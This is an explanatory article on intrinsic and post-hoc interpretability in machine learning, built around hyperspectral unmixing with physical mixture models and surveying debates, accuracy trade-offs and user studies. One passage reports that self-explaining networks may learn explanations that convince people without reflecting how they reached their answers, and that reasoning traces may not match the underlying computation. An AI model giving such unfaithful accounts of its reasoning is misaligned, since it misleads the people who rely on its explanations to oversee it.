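# Intrinsic and Post-Hoc Interpretability: Physical Mixture Models and the Explanation of Learned Models

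## What is a mixture model, and what does explaining a model mean?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. The two main routes to it are intrinsic interpretability and post-hoc explanation. A model is intrinsically interpretable when a person can understand it from its own structure and parameters. A post office's parcel tariff is an everyday example, because a customer who doubts a price can find the table row for the parcel's weight and destination. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model that a separate method supplies after training. Similarly, after a bank refuses a loan, an employee goes back over the decision to work out which facts counted against the applicant, and the bank sends the applicant a letter explaining them. Usage of these terms varies widely, and *Inherently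 Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) has an appendix on the competing definitions.

The field that studies both routes is called explainable AI, but the demand for explanations is older than the name. Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk (2023), in *Explainable AI for Earth Observation*, point to a 1974 United States law that entitles rejected applicants to written reasons, and to early medical software whose designers tried to explain its advice to physicians. They also claim that unmixing hyperspectral images with physical mixture models is intrinsically interpretable. These models are equations that predict the light coming from a patch of ground based on the materials in it. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of what the camera measures and of the neural networks that now often do the unmixing.

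### What a hyperspectral camera records

An ordinary digital camera records three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue light. Multispectral sensors, which many Earth-observing satellites carry, generally record fewer than twenty. A hyperspectral camera splits the light from each point into more than a hundred narrow, adjacent bands, commonly 5 to 10 nanometres apart. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives their typical range as 380 to 2,500 nanometres, whereas visible light ends at around 700. A pixel's spectrum is the curve formed by plotting its numbers against wavelength.

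The curve is useful because materials absorb and scatter light differently at different wavelengths, depending on their molecules and pigments. Two surfaces that look alike in a photograph can have quite different spectra. Before comparing spectra, analysts usually correct for the air between the ground and the sensor, which absorbs and scatters some of the light. The result is reflectance, the share of incoming light that the surface reflects at each wavelength.

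Instruments that record more spectral detail record less spatial detail, because a narrow band lets in little light and the instrument has to gather it from a larger area. EnMAP, a German satellite launched in April 2022, measures more than 200 bands from a height of about 650 kilometres. Its ground resolution is 30 metres by 30 metres, according to the German space agency's mission account (DLR, *EnMAP*), so each pixel covers about the area of two basketball courts. In a suburb, one pixel could include part of a roof, a stretch of road, a lawn and a few tree crowns. The sensor takes only one reading per band for each pixel, so the light from all these surfaces ends up in a single spectrum. *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Dabier, Kervazo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats most pixels in such images as mixtures.

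Sharper images would help only up to a point. Aircraft fly lower and can reduce pixels to one to five metres, but *Integration of Physics-Based and Data-Driven Models for Hyperspectral Image Unmixing* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists causes of mixing that have little to do with pixel size. Materials can mingle closely, and light can bounce off several layered objects before it reaches the camera.

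### Endmembers, abundances and unmixing

An endmember is the spectrum of one pure material in a scene. An abundance is the fraction of a pixel assigned to one endmember. For example, a pixel might have abundances of 50% grass, 30% asphalt and 20% roof tile. The linear mixing model, the most common physical mixture model, predicts the pixel's spectrum as the average of the endmembers, weighted by their abundances, plus noise.

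Unmixing reverses this calculation. The analyst starts with the measured spectrum and looks for the abundances whose predicted spectrum is closest to it. Sometimes the endmembers are already known, either from a library of laboratory measurements or from pixels that seem to contain a single material. When neither the endmembers nor the abundances are known, the analyst has to estimate both from the image, which is called blind unmixing.

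Which materials count as "pure" depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues, 2012) describes a brick pavement with mortar between the bricks and two kinds of plant growing through the cracks. That could make four endmembers, but if the mortar covers very little area, an analyst may prefer to include it in "brick". Someone who needs to measure the mortar may not need to tell the plants apart, while someone who wants to remove an invasive plant and spare the other will. The abundances are fractions of the materials the analyst chose to list.

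Products already in public use show the same thing. Geoscience Australia's *DEA Fractional Cover (Landsat)* (2021) divides every 30-metre square of the continent into green vegetation, dead or dry vegetation, and bare ground, with records back to 1986. The method is still unmixing, even though the Landsat satellites are multispectral and it uses only five bands. Land managers consult the results on matters such as erosion and grazing. NASA publishes a similar three-way split for 60-metre pixels from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station. A smaller dataset from the same instrument, ORNL DAAC's *SISTER EMIT L2B FRCOV V2*, uses four generic endmembers instead: soil, vegetation, water, and snow or ice.

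The Australian product's developers compared its fractions with measurements at 1,565 field sites that they had kept out of the model's training. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 11.9% for green cover, 14.6% for bare ground and 17.1% for dead or dry vegetation. The product also includes an "unmixing error" for each pixel, which is the size of the gap between the measured spectrum and the one the model can reproduce. This error is high over water and cloud, and over soils missing from the training data. Users can therefore see some of the places where the model fits badly without knowing how it works.

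### Trained models and black boxes

The form of a physical mixture model comes from optics, whereas a trained model gets most of its behaviour from examples. Its designers choose a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples well.

A neural network is a trained model made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, usually one that bends or cuts off part of the range. The outputs become the next layer's inputs. Each step is simple arithmetic, but enough steps combined can fit very complicated relationships, including patterns in light that nobody has written down as an equation.

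The autoencoder is an especially important type of network for unmixing. It has an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code. Training adjusts both so that the output closely matches the input. In the version that Dabier and colleagues use, the code has one entry for each material. The encoder's last step forces the entries to be non-negative and to add up to one, as fractions of a pixel should. The decoder is a single matrix multiplication, the same operation as in the linear mixing model. The researchers read the code as abundances and the decoder's weights as endmembers. Few scenes come with a reliable map of what is on the ground, so researchers often train such networks on a single image, judging them mostly by how closely they reproduce its spectra.

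The whole system is much harder to interpret than those two parts suggest. One of Dabier and colleagues' test images, called Samson, has 156 bands and three endmembers. The linear mixing model describes it with three fractions per pixel and 468 numbers for the endmembers, each giving the brightness of one material in one band. In the networks, the encoder works from features, which are numbers that a large, previously trained network computes from the image, and nobody has named these features. In the best-performing version, just enlarging the coarse grid of features to the size of the image takes 9.8 million weights.

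For this reason researchers call neural networks black boxes. The term is slightly misleading, because anyone with the model file can print out every weight. The difficulty, according to Taskin and colleagues, is establishing cause and effect for a given prediction. A post-hoc method tries to recover some of that information from outside the model or from inside it. One simple technique is permutation feature importance, which the textbook chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* uses as its example. It shuffles the values of one input across the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions become. If they barely change, the model was not relying much on that input.

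### The claim and the complaint

Taskin and colleagues call physical unmixing intrinsically interpretable because it represents the data by the spectra of materials and the fraction of each material present. They add that specialists took its interpretability for granted, and often did not mention it, before explainable AI introduced a vocabulary for it.

Others in the field largely agree. Chen and colleagues credit physics-based methods with a clear interpretation because their mixing models are explicit, and warn that a network adopted as a black box may be hard to interpret and may generalise poorly. They also note that physical models can be inaccurate in real scenes with complex, unknown physics. Hong and colleagues list physical interpretability among the reasons the linear model is widely used. But this is agreement among specialists, and as of 2023, according to Taskin and colleagues,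 the unmixing literature had not addressed how to evaluate interpretability. Their claim rests on what the parts of the model stand for, and they cite no study in which people tried to use those parts.

Taskin and colleagues complain that once the word became popular, promises of "interpretable results" or "increased interpretability" appeared in more and more unmixing papers. They say that in most of these papers the phrase referred to the interpretability that unmixing has anyway, to better unmixing performance, or to both, and they left such papers out of their survey. They give no count to support "most", so the complaint is best taken as the judgement of people who had read through the literature.

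Calling a neural network interpretable because its abundance map is easy to read confuses the format of the answer with an explanation of how the network reached it, and greater accuracy would not change that. Suppose an equation and a network produce identical maps of a valley, both showing percentages of named materials. A user who doubts the figure for one field can put the fractions back into the equation and compare the predicted spectrum with the measured one, band by band. She can do the same with the network's decoder if it is linear, but she still does not know why the encoder chose those fractions.

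Some researchers do define interpretability. *Learning Interpretable Deep Disentangled Neural Networks for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023) defines it as letting a human observer understand how the model and algorithm behave, and concedes that it is difficult to define mathematically. The paper then links interpretability to specific design choices. The method adds a flexible nonlinear component to a linear mixing model, and it treats nonlinear mixing and variation in the endmembers as separate effects instead of using one large network for everything. Readers may dispute whether these choices make the method interpretable enough, but the claim is about the model and not only its results.

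Two unrelated ideas have names similar to "physical mixture model". A Gaussian mixture model is a statistical description of data as coming from several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. In its usual form, each data point comes from just one cluster, so a value of 0.3 for "grass" would mean a 30% chance that the pixel belongs to the grass cluster. In a physical mixture model, the same value means that grass makes up 30% of the pixel. A mixture of experts is a neural network with several sub-networks and a component that selects which of them to use for each input, so it mixes computations. Gaussian mixtures do appear in unmixing research. For example, a 2018 paper by Zhou and colleagues, cited in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (2026), uses one to represent the variability of endmembers.

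A model's output can be easy to understand and still be wrong. A farmer can understand "30% dry grass" whatever is actually growing in the field. The figure may not measure grass correctly if some of the light bounced from leaf to soil on its way to the sensor. More than one set of fractions might also fit the same spectrum equally well. Geoscience Australia warns that some bare soils resemble dead vegetation closely enough to make its model unstable. Autoencoders raise a different problem, since a network can output numbers labelled "abundance" without having found them in any way a physicist would recognise. And most neural networks have nothing to do with light or materials. If we can read the physical model because we know from optics what its parts stand for, how could we learn what the parts of a network that writes text stand for?

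## How is the line between intrinsic and post-hoc drawn?

The parcel tariff and the bank's refusal letter differ in four ways at once. The post office draws up its tariff before any parcel arrives, whereas the bank's employee starts work after the decision. The customer reads the same table that the clerk used to set the price, but the letter comes from someone who reviewed the case afterward. The tariff is also simple enough that almost anyone can look up a weight and a destination. Finally, the table row cannot mislead the customer about how the clerk arrived at the price, while a letter can leave out the reason that mattered.

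Researchers use all four differences to separate intrinsic interpretability from post-hoc explanation, often without specifying which one they mean. This causes no problem for a tariff, because all four lead to the same label, but for many models they lead to different ones. Two people can then give the same system opposite labels even though they agree on the facts.

### Four criteria

One criterion is whether the understanding comes before or after training has fixed the model. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use this criterion in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*.

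Others divide the field by the source of the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the practice she opposes as building a second model to explain the first. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023), which uses "ante-hoc" to mean intrinsic, draws a finer line. It calls an insight endogenous if it comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features, and exogenous if it relies on a separate explanatory model or a different representation of the data. As a practical test, the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) requires the interpretable parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The post office's table passes this test because altering a row changes the price,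 but the bank employee's letter fails it because rewriting the letter doesn't get the applicant a loan.

Comprehension of an explanation depends on the person as well as the model. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, treats the recipient's understanding as something to test by experiment rather than assume once a model's contents are visible.

The dispute over faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, is mostly about whether it is guaranteed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed, but objects that nothing in standard practice ensures they do, because the model was not trained to support them.

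Writers also disagree about how "interpretability" and "explainability" are related, and Zhong finds three incompatible positions. Some hold that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default, others hold that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and others use the words interchangeably.

### What there is to follow: Lipton's three answers

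*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else can be learned from the model. Lipton adds that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques are meant to uncover what a model's parameters do. His more lasting contribution was dividing transparency into three properties.

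A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Lipton notes that mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but at the time they had no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

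A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arranges these properties as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not require this nesting. Suppose a credit model adds two scores from a data broker who will not reveal what they measure. The model is simulatable in Lipton's sense because anyone can do the sum in their head, but it is not decomposable because they do not know what the inputs mean.

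Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a small linear model can mislead someone who reads its weights one at a time. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. He therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to state which definition they are using and show that the model meets it.

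### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is concerned with decisions where errors can seriously harm people, such as those about bail and medical treatment. Her definition of an interpretable model is broader than simulatability. It covers models whose form is constrained so that they are useful to someone or obey what people know about the domain, and her examples include physical constraints. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) extends this idea and suggests that most of applied Bayesian statistics could qualify, because its models follow an interpretable account of how the data arose. A physical mixture model is intrinsically interpretable under this definition, regardless of how many bands the camera has.

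Her main argument is that no useful explanation of a black box can be completely faithful to it. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the black box, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

Agreement on outputs is also not enough, as Rudin shows with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a second model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. She argues only that the journalists' model could not settle what COMPAS computes,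 which she does not claim to know.

The argument is strong against a second model that stands in for the whole of the first, but weaker against more limited explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed a decision, such as that an applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the debt and running the model again. Sokol and Vogt count such statements as truthful about the model's behaviour, though partial and not valid for other applicants. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), critics charge that any match between a post-hoc explanation and a black box's reasoning is mere chance. This charge therefore goes too far if it covers the model's behaviour as well as its inner workings. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on the practical grounds that the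 smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person, and that a judge or loan officer still cannot tell how to combine the model's result with facts outside the database.

She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both rules matter only if interpretable models often perform well enough to replace black boxes.

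### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Many authors assume that more interpretable models are less accurate. Taskin and colleagues write that accuracy typically falls as interpretability rises, and that this is why most researchers explain black boxes instead of building transparent models. Another survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes the same trade-off as a general tendency. Both surveys illustrate it with a chart that ranks types of model. Rudin objects to an earlier chart of this kind from DARPA, the American defence research agency, because it was not generated from data and its axes have no units.

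Rudin accepts that a trade-off can occur, but argues that it is not inevitable and is often negligible when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of convictions. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of those factors, more than half of the COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

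CORELS chooses its rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

λ is the penalty for each extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Rudin's own method therefore trades accuracy against size. She disputes how much accuracy people usually have to give up, which is an empirical question.

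*XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a measure of classification quality for which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, came within 0.04 of the best black box on three datasets and fell more than 0.4 short on three others. On one of those others, a decision tree closed most of the gap, scoring 0.932 against 0.358 for logistic regression and 0.974 for the best black box. The loss in performance from using an interpretable model therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and also on which interpretable model the analyst tries.

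Other studies suggest something similar. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from the pharmaceutical industry, where opaque combinations of models were more accurate than trees and rule lists, but by a limited margin. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and did not find interpretable models inherently more explainable.

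Some of the best recent results come from systems that are only partly interpretable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), the model makes each prediction by weighting known examples by their similarity to the new case, and users can inspect the weights. Across 55 datasets, its three versions averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy, against 82.91% for an opaque counterpart. However, the model computes similarity from 512 numbers produced by a neural network. In a diagnosis, a user can see which earlier patients counted towards the prediction but not what made them similar to the new patient. The result shows that this last step can be made visible with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that the whole model can.

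Gambhir and colleagues contrast interpretability with expressivity, the range of functions that a model can approximate. Constraining a model's form always shrinks that range, but it harms accuracy only if one of the excluded functions would have fitted the problem better. An analyst who knows the right form in advance loses no accuracy by imposing it, and may gain some if the constraint stops the model from fitting noise. Rudin describes another gain, from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the models let her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions considerably. Comparisons on fixed datasets leave out this kind of improvement. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build.

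### Transparent to whom?

Sokol and Vogt accept that high-stakes uses often need a constrained model of the kind Rudin recommends. They object that her definition is about engineering and assumes readers with technical training and domain knowledge, so a model can satisfy it and still be useless to a patient. They summarise their position with a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach, which defines explainability as the result of reasoning applied to transparency in a given context. Transparency is necessary, but a person or an algorithm still has to do the reasoning.

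People can get this reasoning wrong even when they can see the whole model. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which participants looked at a drawing of a decision tree and tried to name the most important feature. They tended to choose the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct. This fits the definition adopted in *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025), where an explanation is an inference that someone draws by interpreting evidence from the model, and the evidence alone has no meaning.

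Sokol and Vogt imagine a short linear model whose inputs are embeddings, which are unnamed numbers from another network. The formula is completely visible and fits on one line, but no amount of reasoning lets a reader connect any of it to the world.

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish "interpretability", the ability to understand or approximate how a model works, from "explainability", the ability to map that understanding onto existing scientific knowledge. Explainability in this sense is different from post-hoc explanation, and a scientist can pursue either interpretability or explainability by design or after training. Sokol and Vogt's model on embeddings has an interpretable structure but no link to existing scientific knowledge. Some respectable models in physics also lack this link. For example, cosmologists use simple formulas to describe how matter is distributed inside clumps of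 dark matter. They know what each parameter does to the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

Gambhir and colleagues say the reverse combination hardly exists, because a scientist has to identify some part or behaviour of a model before relating it to anything. They treat both properties as matters of degree and admit that their ranking of models is subjective. They think machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in being larger. On their account, Newton's law of gravity is very interpretable because a person can work out how the force changes with mass and distance. It would still be very interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. Whether the constant is right is a separate question that depends on data and the rest of physics.

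Calling a physical mixture model "intrinsically interpretable" tends to merge two claims. The first is that the model's structure is a weighted sum, which anyone who knows arithmetic can follow. The second is that the curves in the sum have a physical meaning, for example that one of them is the spectrum of dry grass. This second claim relies on knowledge about the world, and the arithmetic cannot establish it.

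### Half-open models and the search for a third way

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe intrinsic and post-hoc research as two schools with incompatible beliefs. The intrinsic school believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the post-hoc school believes that black boxes can be explained too, although it may be very hard, and that black boxes will be more widely applicable. Madsen and colleagues think neither school has had much success.

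They argue against the intrinsic school that designers often constrain only part of a network and then advertise the whole as interpretable. Their main example is attention, a mechanism in language models that takes a weighted sum of intermediate results. The weights show exactly how much each intermediate result contributed to the sum. Many researchers read them as the importance of individual words, but earlier layers have already mixed information between the words, so a large weight at one position may reflect a word somewhere else. It is similarly easy to mistake an unmixing autoencoder with a linear decoder and a large encoder for a fully interpretable model.

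Post-hoc methods have a different weakness, in their view, which is that researchers who have no control over the model cannot tell when they have found a faithful method. Researchers propose a method, others show that it is unfaithful, and the cycle repeats.

They put forward three alternatives, all of which use training to prepare a flexible network for explanation:

- Developers can train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. Early versions trained the explainer and the predictor together, and the explainer often learned to smuggle the prediction into the explanation.
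- Developers can make faithfulness easy to measure. If certain words really mattered, deleting them should change the prediction. An ordinary network may react to the gap in the text instead, because it has never seen one, so the developers train it on incomplete inputs beforehand.
- A model can output an explanation together with its prediction, as chatbots already do when users ask them for reasons.

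The first two do not fit the timing criterion, because the developers prepare for the explanation before training but an algorithm extracts it afterward. Any rule based on timing has to specify whether the preparation or the extraction counts. Madsen and colleagues present all three as early ideas and do not predict which, if any, will last.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, is another candidate for a third category. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates it from post-hoc explanation because it looks for explanations already present in the network, rather than stories that happen to match the network's behaviour. This distinction depends on where the explanation comes from, and mechanistic interpretability is still post-hoc in the sense that it is done after training.

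### Where the criteria disagree

A few awkward cases show how far apart the criteria can drift.

| Case | Timing | Source | Can a person follow it? | Is it guaranteed to be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with 500 inputs | Before training | The model | Each term, but not the whole | Yes |
| Very deep decision tree | Before training | The model | One path, but not the whole | Yes |
| Rules extracted from that tree | After training | The model's own structure | Yes, if they are short | Yes, for the cases they cover |
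| Counterfactual checked on a black box | After training | A separate search | Yes | Yes, for one case |
| Network that explains itself in words | During training | The model | Yes | No |

A regression with 500 inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Because the model computes its predictions with these weights, reading them cannot be unfaithful to the model. But someone who needs five seconds per term would take about 42 minutes to reproduce one prediction, and would probably still lack an overall picture of the model. The model is still decomposable as long as its inputs have meanings, and Sokol and Vogt note that its additive structure lets a reader study a few inputs at a time. The reader also has to distinguish how the model uses an input from that input's effect in the world. In Lipton's flu example, a positive weight on vaccination is an accurate description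 of how the model predicts flu risk, even if vaccination protects people.

A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree 30 questions deep can have more than a billion end points, too many for anyone to read, but each prediction needs only 30 answers. Lipton distinguishes between the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction, and a deep tree does badly on the first and well on the second. The benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting the depth of its trees.

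If the tree is large, an algorithm can extract short rules from it, or compare two neighbouring end points to find what would change a decision. This happens after training, so it is post-hoc by timing. But the information comes from the tree itself, and Sokol and Vogt argue that it is guaranteed to be truthful. They conclude that explanations are much more usefully distinguished by their source than by when they are produced.

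The self-explaining network is the most troublesome case because it easily passes three of the criteria. It is trained to explain, the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, and the explanation is in plain language. Yet Madsen and colleagues find little evidence that such explanations are faithful. The network learns from examples of good explanations written by people who cannot see how it works, so training rewards explanations that convince people. Lipton had raised the same worry about an earlier system that learned from human players to describe a game-playing program's strategy.

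By the causal test from the language-model survey, an explanation written after the answer is not part of the computation that produced it, because editing the explanation cannot change the answer. Reasoning written before the answer may influence what follows. Gambhir and colleagues list such reasoning traces among intrinsic methods, but warn that they do not necessarily reflect the underlying computation.

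Timing is the least informative of the four criteria, since an explanation produced after training can be exact and one built in by design can be false. Source is a better guide to faithfulness, but the self-explaining network shows that it guarantees faithfulness only when the explanation is part of the computation. Neither source nor faithfulness determines whether anyone understands the explanation.

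### Do people do better with transparent models?

For the most thorough test, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with rare exceptions, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

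In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This difference disappeared in the second experiment, which repeated the design with 750 people and lower prices.

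The researchers also deliberately included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment produced the same result.

Seeing the model's weights seems to have distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. The fourth, with 800 participants, added a message pointing out the strange combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the message, but there was no significant difference with it. Too much information also hurt in ordinary cases. In the first two experiments, the transparent eight-feature model led to the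 worst estimates of any version, which suggests that showing people a regression with 500 inputs may also work poorly.

These results are limited to one simple model and members of the public. The researchers also acknowledge that transparency was useful to them, because reading the model's weight on bathrooms let them design the trap. Visible weights may help a specialist looking for a model's weak points but hinder a customer pricing a flat.

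*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transparency makes people more willing to use a model. In the pre-registered study, 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The model was a generalised additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input, such as temperature or time of day, and adds up the values. Half of the experimental conditions included the curves. Showing them modestly increased the number of people who chose to use the model, but the increase was not statistically significant. Errors were also slightly lower. Letting people adjust the predictions had a much clearer effect on their willingness to use the model. With only 40 to 56 people in each of six groups, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the curves. It also found that people can improve on a good model's predictions,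 as 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model had access to them.

Professionals may gain more. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep specialists mark brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep alone, with a black-box assistant, and with what the researchers call a transparent "white-box" assistant. When the specialists used the assistant to check their completed work, the white-box version improved their median performance at finding individual disturbances by about 30% over the black-box version. It also took more time. Seven of the eight would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

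The "white box" label can mislead, however, because both versions used the same neural network. The "white box" version added a post-hoc method that highlights influential parts of the recording, along with displays such as the network's confidence. If the line is drawn by timing, the study's most encouraging result therefore supports post-hoc explanation. The study also included only eight people, and we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the highlighting and how much from the confidence scores, which are helpful without explaining anything.

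Studies like this are rare. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 20% of evaluations in explainable AI involved users, and about 5% involved real users doing their real work. A cheaper option is to replace the people with language models, which read an explanation and then predict what the explained model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that these language models can base their predictions on prior knowledge of the task instead of the explanations. A high score may then mean only that the language model could have predicted the answers without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) guards against this by collecting predictions from both human participants and language models before and after they see the explanation, and crediting the explanation only with the improvement.

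## Why is a physical mixing model interpretable by construction?

The linear mixing model predicts a pixel's spectrum by averaging the spectra of the materials in it. Its arithmetic is as simple as Sokol and Vogt's one-line formula, whose inputs are meaningless. Unlike that formula, the mixing model follows from an account of where the light went, and each quantity in it gets its meaning from a step in that account.

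### Deriving the model

A single pixel might show a square patch of evenly sunlit ground, with grass and bare soil in separate areas. Keshava and Mustard (2002) compare such a surface to a checkerboard. They assume that each packet of light meets only one material before it leaves the surface, and that each material has roughly the same spectrum wherever it appears in the scene.

In a single band, grass might reflect 50% of the light that reaches it and soil 30%. If grass covers 60% of the patch, it receives 60% of the light and reflects half of that, or 30% of all the light falling on the patch. The soil receives the other 40% and reflects 30% of that, or 12% of the total. The sensor cannot separate the light from different parts of the patch, so it records the sum, a reflectance of 42%. According to Bioucas-Dias and colleagues, the light from the two materials stays almost completely separate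 until it mixes inside the instrument.

The same reasoning works for any number of materials and bands. Written for all the bands at once, it gives

y = Ea + n

- y is the measured spectrum, with one number for each band. In reflectance, each number is a share of the incoming light and has no unit.
- E is a table of endmembers, with a column for each material and a row for each band. Its entries are in the same units as y.
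- a is the list of abundances. Each one is the share of the patch's area that a material covers, so it has no unit either.
- n is whatever the sum leaves out, including sensor noise and errors in the model. It has the same units as y.

Analysts can also unmix radiance, which is the power of the light per unit of area, direction and wavelength. *Hyper-spectral Unmixing algorithms for remote compositional surface mapping* (Gimenez Zapiola, Boselli and colleagues, 2025) gives its usual unit as watts per square metre, per micrometre, per steradian (a measure of solid angle). The equation keeps its form, and the abundances are still fractions of area, but the endmembers must also be measured in radiance. Radiance changes with the lighting, so it is less suitable than reflectance for identifying a material.

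The derivation constrains the abundances in two ways. They cannot be negative, because a material cannot cover a negative area, and they must add up to one, because together the materials fill the patch. An ordinary regression does not have these constraints, so its weights can take any value that improves the fit.

### Working back from the pixel

Unmixing starts from y and looks for a. Suppose an image has three bands, in red, near-infrared and shortwave infrared light, and the endmembers are known:

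| | Red | Near-infrared | Shortwave infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Soil | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Pixel | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The numbers are invented, but they follow a real pattern: leaves absorb most red light and reflect a lot of near-infrared.

We can treat each spectrum as a point whose coordinates are its three reflectances. Every mixture of soil and vegetation lies on the straight line between their two points. Going from soil to vegetation changes the bands by (−0.15, 0.20, −0.10). Going from soil to the pixel changes them by (−0.09, 0.12, −0.06), which is exactly 0.6 times as much in every band. The pixel is therefore 60% of the way from soil to vegetation, so its abundances are 60% vegetation and 40% soil.

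Real measurements are noisy, and a noisy pixel will usually lie a little off the line. The analyst then projects it, which means finding the nearest point on the line. To do this, she multiplies the two sets of changes band by band, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared changes from soil to vegetation:

(0.0135 + 0.0240 + 0.0060) / (0.0225 + 0.0400 + 0.0100) = 0.0435 / 0.0725 = 0.60

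If noise raised the red reading from 0.11 to 0.12, the same calculation would give 58% vegetation, and the predicted spectrum would differ from the measured one by less than 0.01 in each band.

This method is called least squares because the nearest point is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between the measured and predicted spectra. With three materials, the possible mixtures fill a triangle, and with more, they fill its higher-dimensional equivalent. A computer searches for the nearest point using the same rule. When the search obeys both constraints, researchers call it fully constrained least squares.

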